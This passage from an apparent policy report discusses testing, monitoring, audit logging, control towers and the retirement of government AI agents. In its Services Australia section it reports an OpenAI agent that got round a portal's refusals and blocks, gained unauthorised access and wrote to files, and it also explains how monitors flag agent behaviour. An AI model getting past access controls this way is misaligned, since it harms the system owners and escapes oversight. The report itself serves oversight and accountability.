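| Contents | 300 fixed cases, including every error found so far, plus the permission tests and a stop test | 10,000 new cases, samples for claimant groups, red teaming with a new budget, a seeded-error test and an updated assurance case |
| Time | A few hours | About 20 working days |
| Triggers | A security patch, a refresh of the address directory or a repaired connection to another system | A new model or tool, wider permissions, instructions that alter decisions, a new group of claimants, an unexplained serious error or a failed quick check |
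| After a pass | The agent continues at its current stage | The official decides whether to sign again, and the agent restarts at stage 1 |

A quick check finds only large faults. Even 300 randomly chosen cases with no errors would only rule out an error rate above 1 per cent, which is ten times the limit. The approval lapses after any change to the instructions, so even correcting a spelling mistake requires a new signature, but the official can reasonably sign for such a small change after a quick check.

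Boban gives the example of a team that reruns its whole test suite after a monthly model update and reports a 98 per cent pass rate, with the rest under review as known, non-critical issues. The agency should also compare the individual failures with last month's, because the pass rate could stay at 98 per cent even if more serious faults had replaced the old ones.

### Monitoring and logs

Under Australia's addendum on agents, agencies must continuously monitor each agent as well as the whole system. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests watching the sequence of the agent's actions, errors from failed tool calls, stale or leaked memory, and changes in authorisations. For the address-change agent, a sudden rise in requests that the record system refuses would be a useful warning, because it could mean an attack, a changed model or a broken connection.

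Such monitoring would still miss a plausible wrong address, so caseworkers also need to read a random sample of completed cases.

#### Reconstructing an action

Suppose a claimant complains in June that the agency has been sending her letters to the wrong house since March. An auditor can't find out what happened by running the agent again, because it may give a different answer. The log needs to contain:

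- the claimant's message and letter, as the text that the model received
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools
- every tool call, with the exact values passed and the reply
- the agent's identity, its permissions at the time and any caseworker's approval
- the record before and after the change
- the letter that the agency sent, and the time of each step

The Digital Transformation Agency also wants agents to produce reasoning logs that people can audit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest flagging cases where an agent's actions differ from its stated intentions. Where the two conflict, the auditor should rely on the tool calls.

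#### Who holds the logs

The agency should hold the logs itself, in a store that the agent, its developers and the supplier cannot alter. Each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, which makes later edits or deletions detectable. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen argues for a record signed at each step that an auditor can verify independently of the supplier. She runs a company that sells controls for agents, but her argument is sound. The supplier's logs are still worth requesting, because a mismatch between the two sets may expose a fault in either.

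A full log is also a second store of private information. It may contain the new address of someone hiding from a violent partner, and staff who can't open that person's case may be able to read the log. The agency can reduce this risk by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy, along with a digital fingerprint that shows whether the document has changed. It should also restrict and record access to the log, and delete entries once nobody can challenge the decision and no other rule requires keeping them.

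The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, partly because of long chains of reasoning. This service can easily store them. If the software sends the model 60 kilobytes of text at each of eight steps, the logs take up about half a megabyte a case, or 84 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. But the seven caseworkers could not read them all. At five minutes a case, 174,000 cases would take 14,500 hours, more than their entire annual review time. The security agencies advise giving priority to incidents such as actions that a control or a human reviewer refused.

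### The UAE's control tower

The United Arab Emirates reports the most ambitious monitoring of government agents. Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, told a conference in Dubai in October 2026 that every deployed agent must connect to an "Agent Control Tower", according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). WAM is the state news agency, so this is an official account but not a technical one. He added that both agents and people carry out audits. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* quotes him as saying that the system logs every action and every "thought" of each federal agent.

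With a central system like this, a ministry can't easily forget that it has an agent running, and a fault found in one agent can prompt checks of others that use the same model. Under Australia's addendum, agencies "must" monitor their agents and "should" have a control tower, which the Digital Transformation Agency defines as a central layer for monitoring and managing agents, including their versions, costs and compliance. One suggested function of the control tower is to make sure that each agent uses the best available model. An agency should not automate that, because every switch of model would require revalidation.

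The public accounts of the UAE's tower leave out most of what an assurer would need, including the number of connected agents, the errors found and the time taken to find them. They also don't make clear whether the tower can block an action or only record it. An auditing agent may miss mistakes if it uses the same model as the agent it checks. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), an official page from September, describes the wider programme but does not mention the tower.

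The UAE plans to use agents in half of its government sectors, services and operations within two years. Al Olama said that officials had mapped all services and excluded about 30 per cent because the risk of a mistake was too high. He also called any effect on a person's livelihood a "red line", which would probably exclude the address-change agent. But the government's first agents include one for tax auditing, and an audit can affect someone's livelihood. Officials presumably make the decisions there, but the reports don't say so.

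In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agents and a shared platform called FedAI, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* reports a target of running at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure. That could give the government much more control over its logs and over when its models change.

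### The Services Australia incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that delivers the country's health and welfare payments. The incident shows how long an agency can remain unaware of an agent's actions, but it is not evidence about how a government's own agent would behave.

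| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| 11 August | OpenAI becomes aware of the incident, 54 days later |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government, after another 30 days |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |

The August date comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), which relays a BetaNews account. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent did reach non-public files and, according to Mynavi News, wrote to files in the system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Early reports named three other government websites that the agent might have affected, but Marles later described its activity there as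 entirely normal.

Other agencies can learn most from the failure to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. Conventional monitoring can catch a run of refusals followed by a success, without identifying whether a person or an agent caused it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators will examine why government systems missed the breach. The portal was an old system, and the minister for government services has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

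The incident also supports McMullen's case for independent records. If an agency has no logs of its own, it has to rely on the company whose agent caused the problem to tell it which files the agent opened.

OpenAI was slow to report the incident. According to Mynavi News, it wrote to a public mailbox meant for researchers who report security weaknesses, which delayed the news in reaching ministers. Its chief executive had met Marles on 1 September without mentioning the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well. A notification clause in a supplier's contract protects only that supplier's customers, and an outside agent may belong to a company that has no contract with the agency. Agencies therefore need a public address for incident reports and someone who reads them daily and can alert senior staff.

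### Retiring an agent

An agent that an agency has stopped using can still do harm if its credentials still work or a scheduled job restarts it. The Digital Transformation Agency warns of lingering access and unintended activity when agencies don't shut an agent down securely and promptly. Statement 40 of its main AI standard calls for a plan that defines what an agency will shut down or reuse, an analysis of the effect on services, and advance notice of the retirement. Statement 41 covers the shutdown itself, including wiping equipment and keeping compliance records. For agents, the shutdown also covers each one's processes, memory, tools and logs.

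To retire the address-change agent, the agency would first stop sending it new cases, then finish or hand over the open ones. Next it would withdraw the agent's credentials, check that no system still accepts them, cancel its scheduled jobs, close its account with the model's supplier and remove the network connection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of authorised agents with the agents in operation. This can also reveal a retired agent that is still running.

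The agency should delete the agent's memory and ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted any stored prompts and any version of the model trained on the agency's data. Before wiping the logs, the agency should archive the records it must keep. A claimant may challenge a decision months after the agent and its model are gone, so caseworkers must be able to open the archive without the agent's software.
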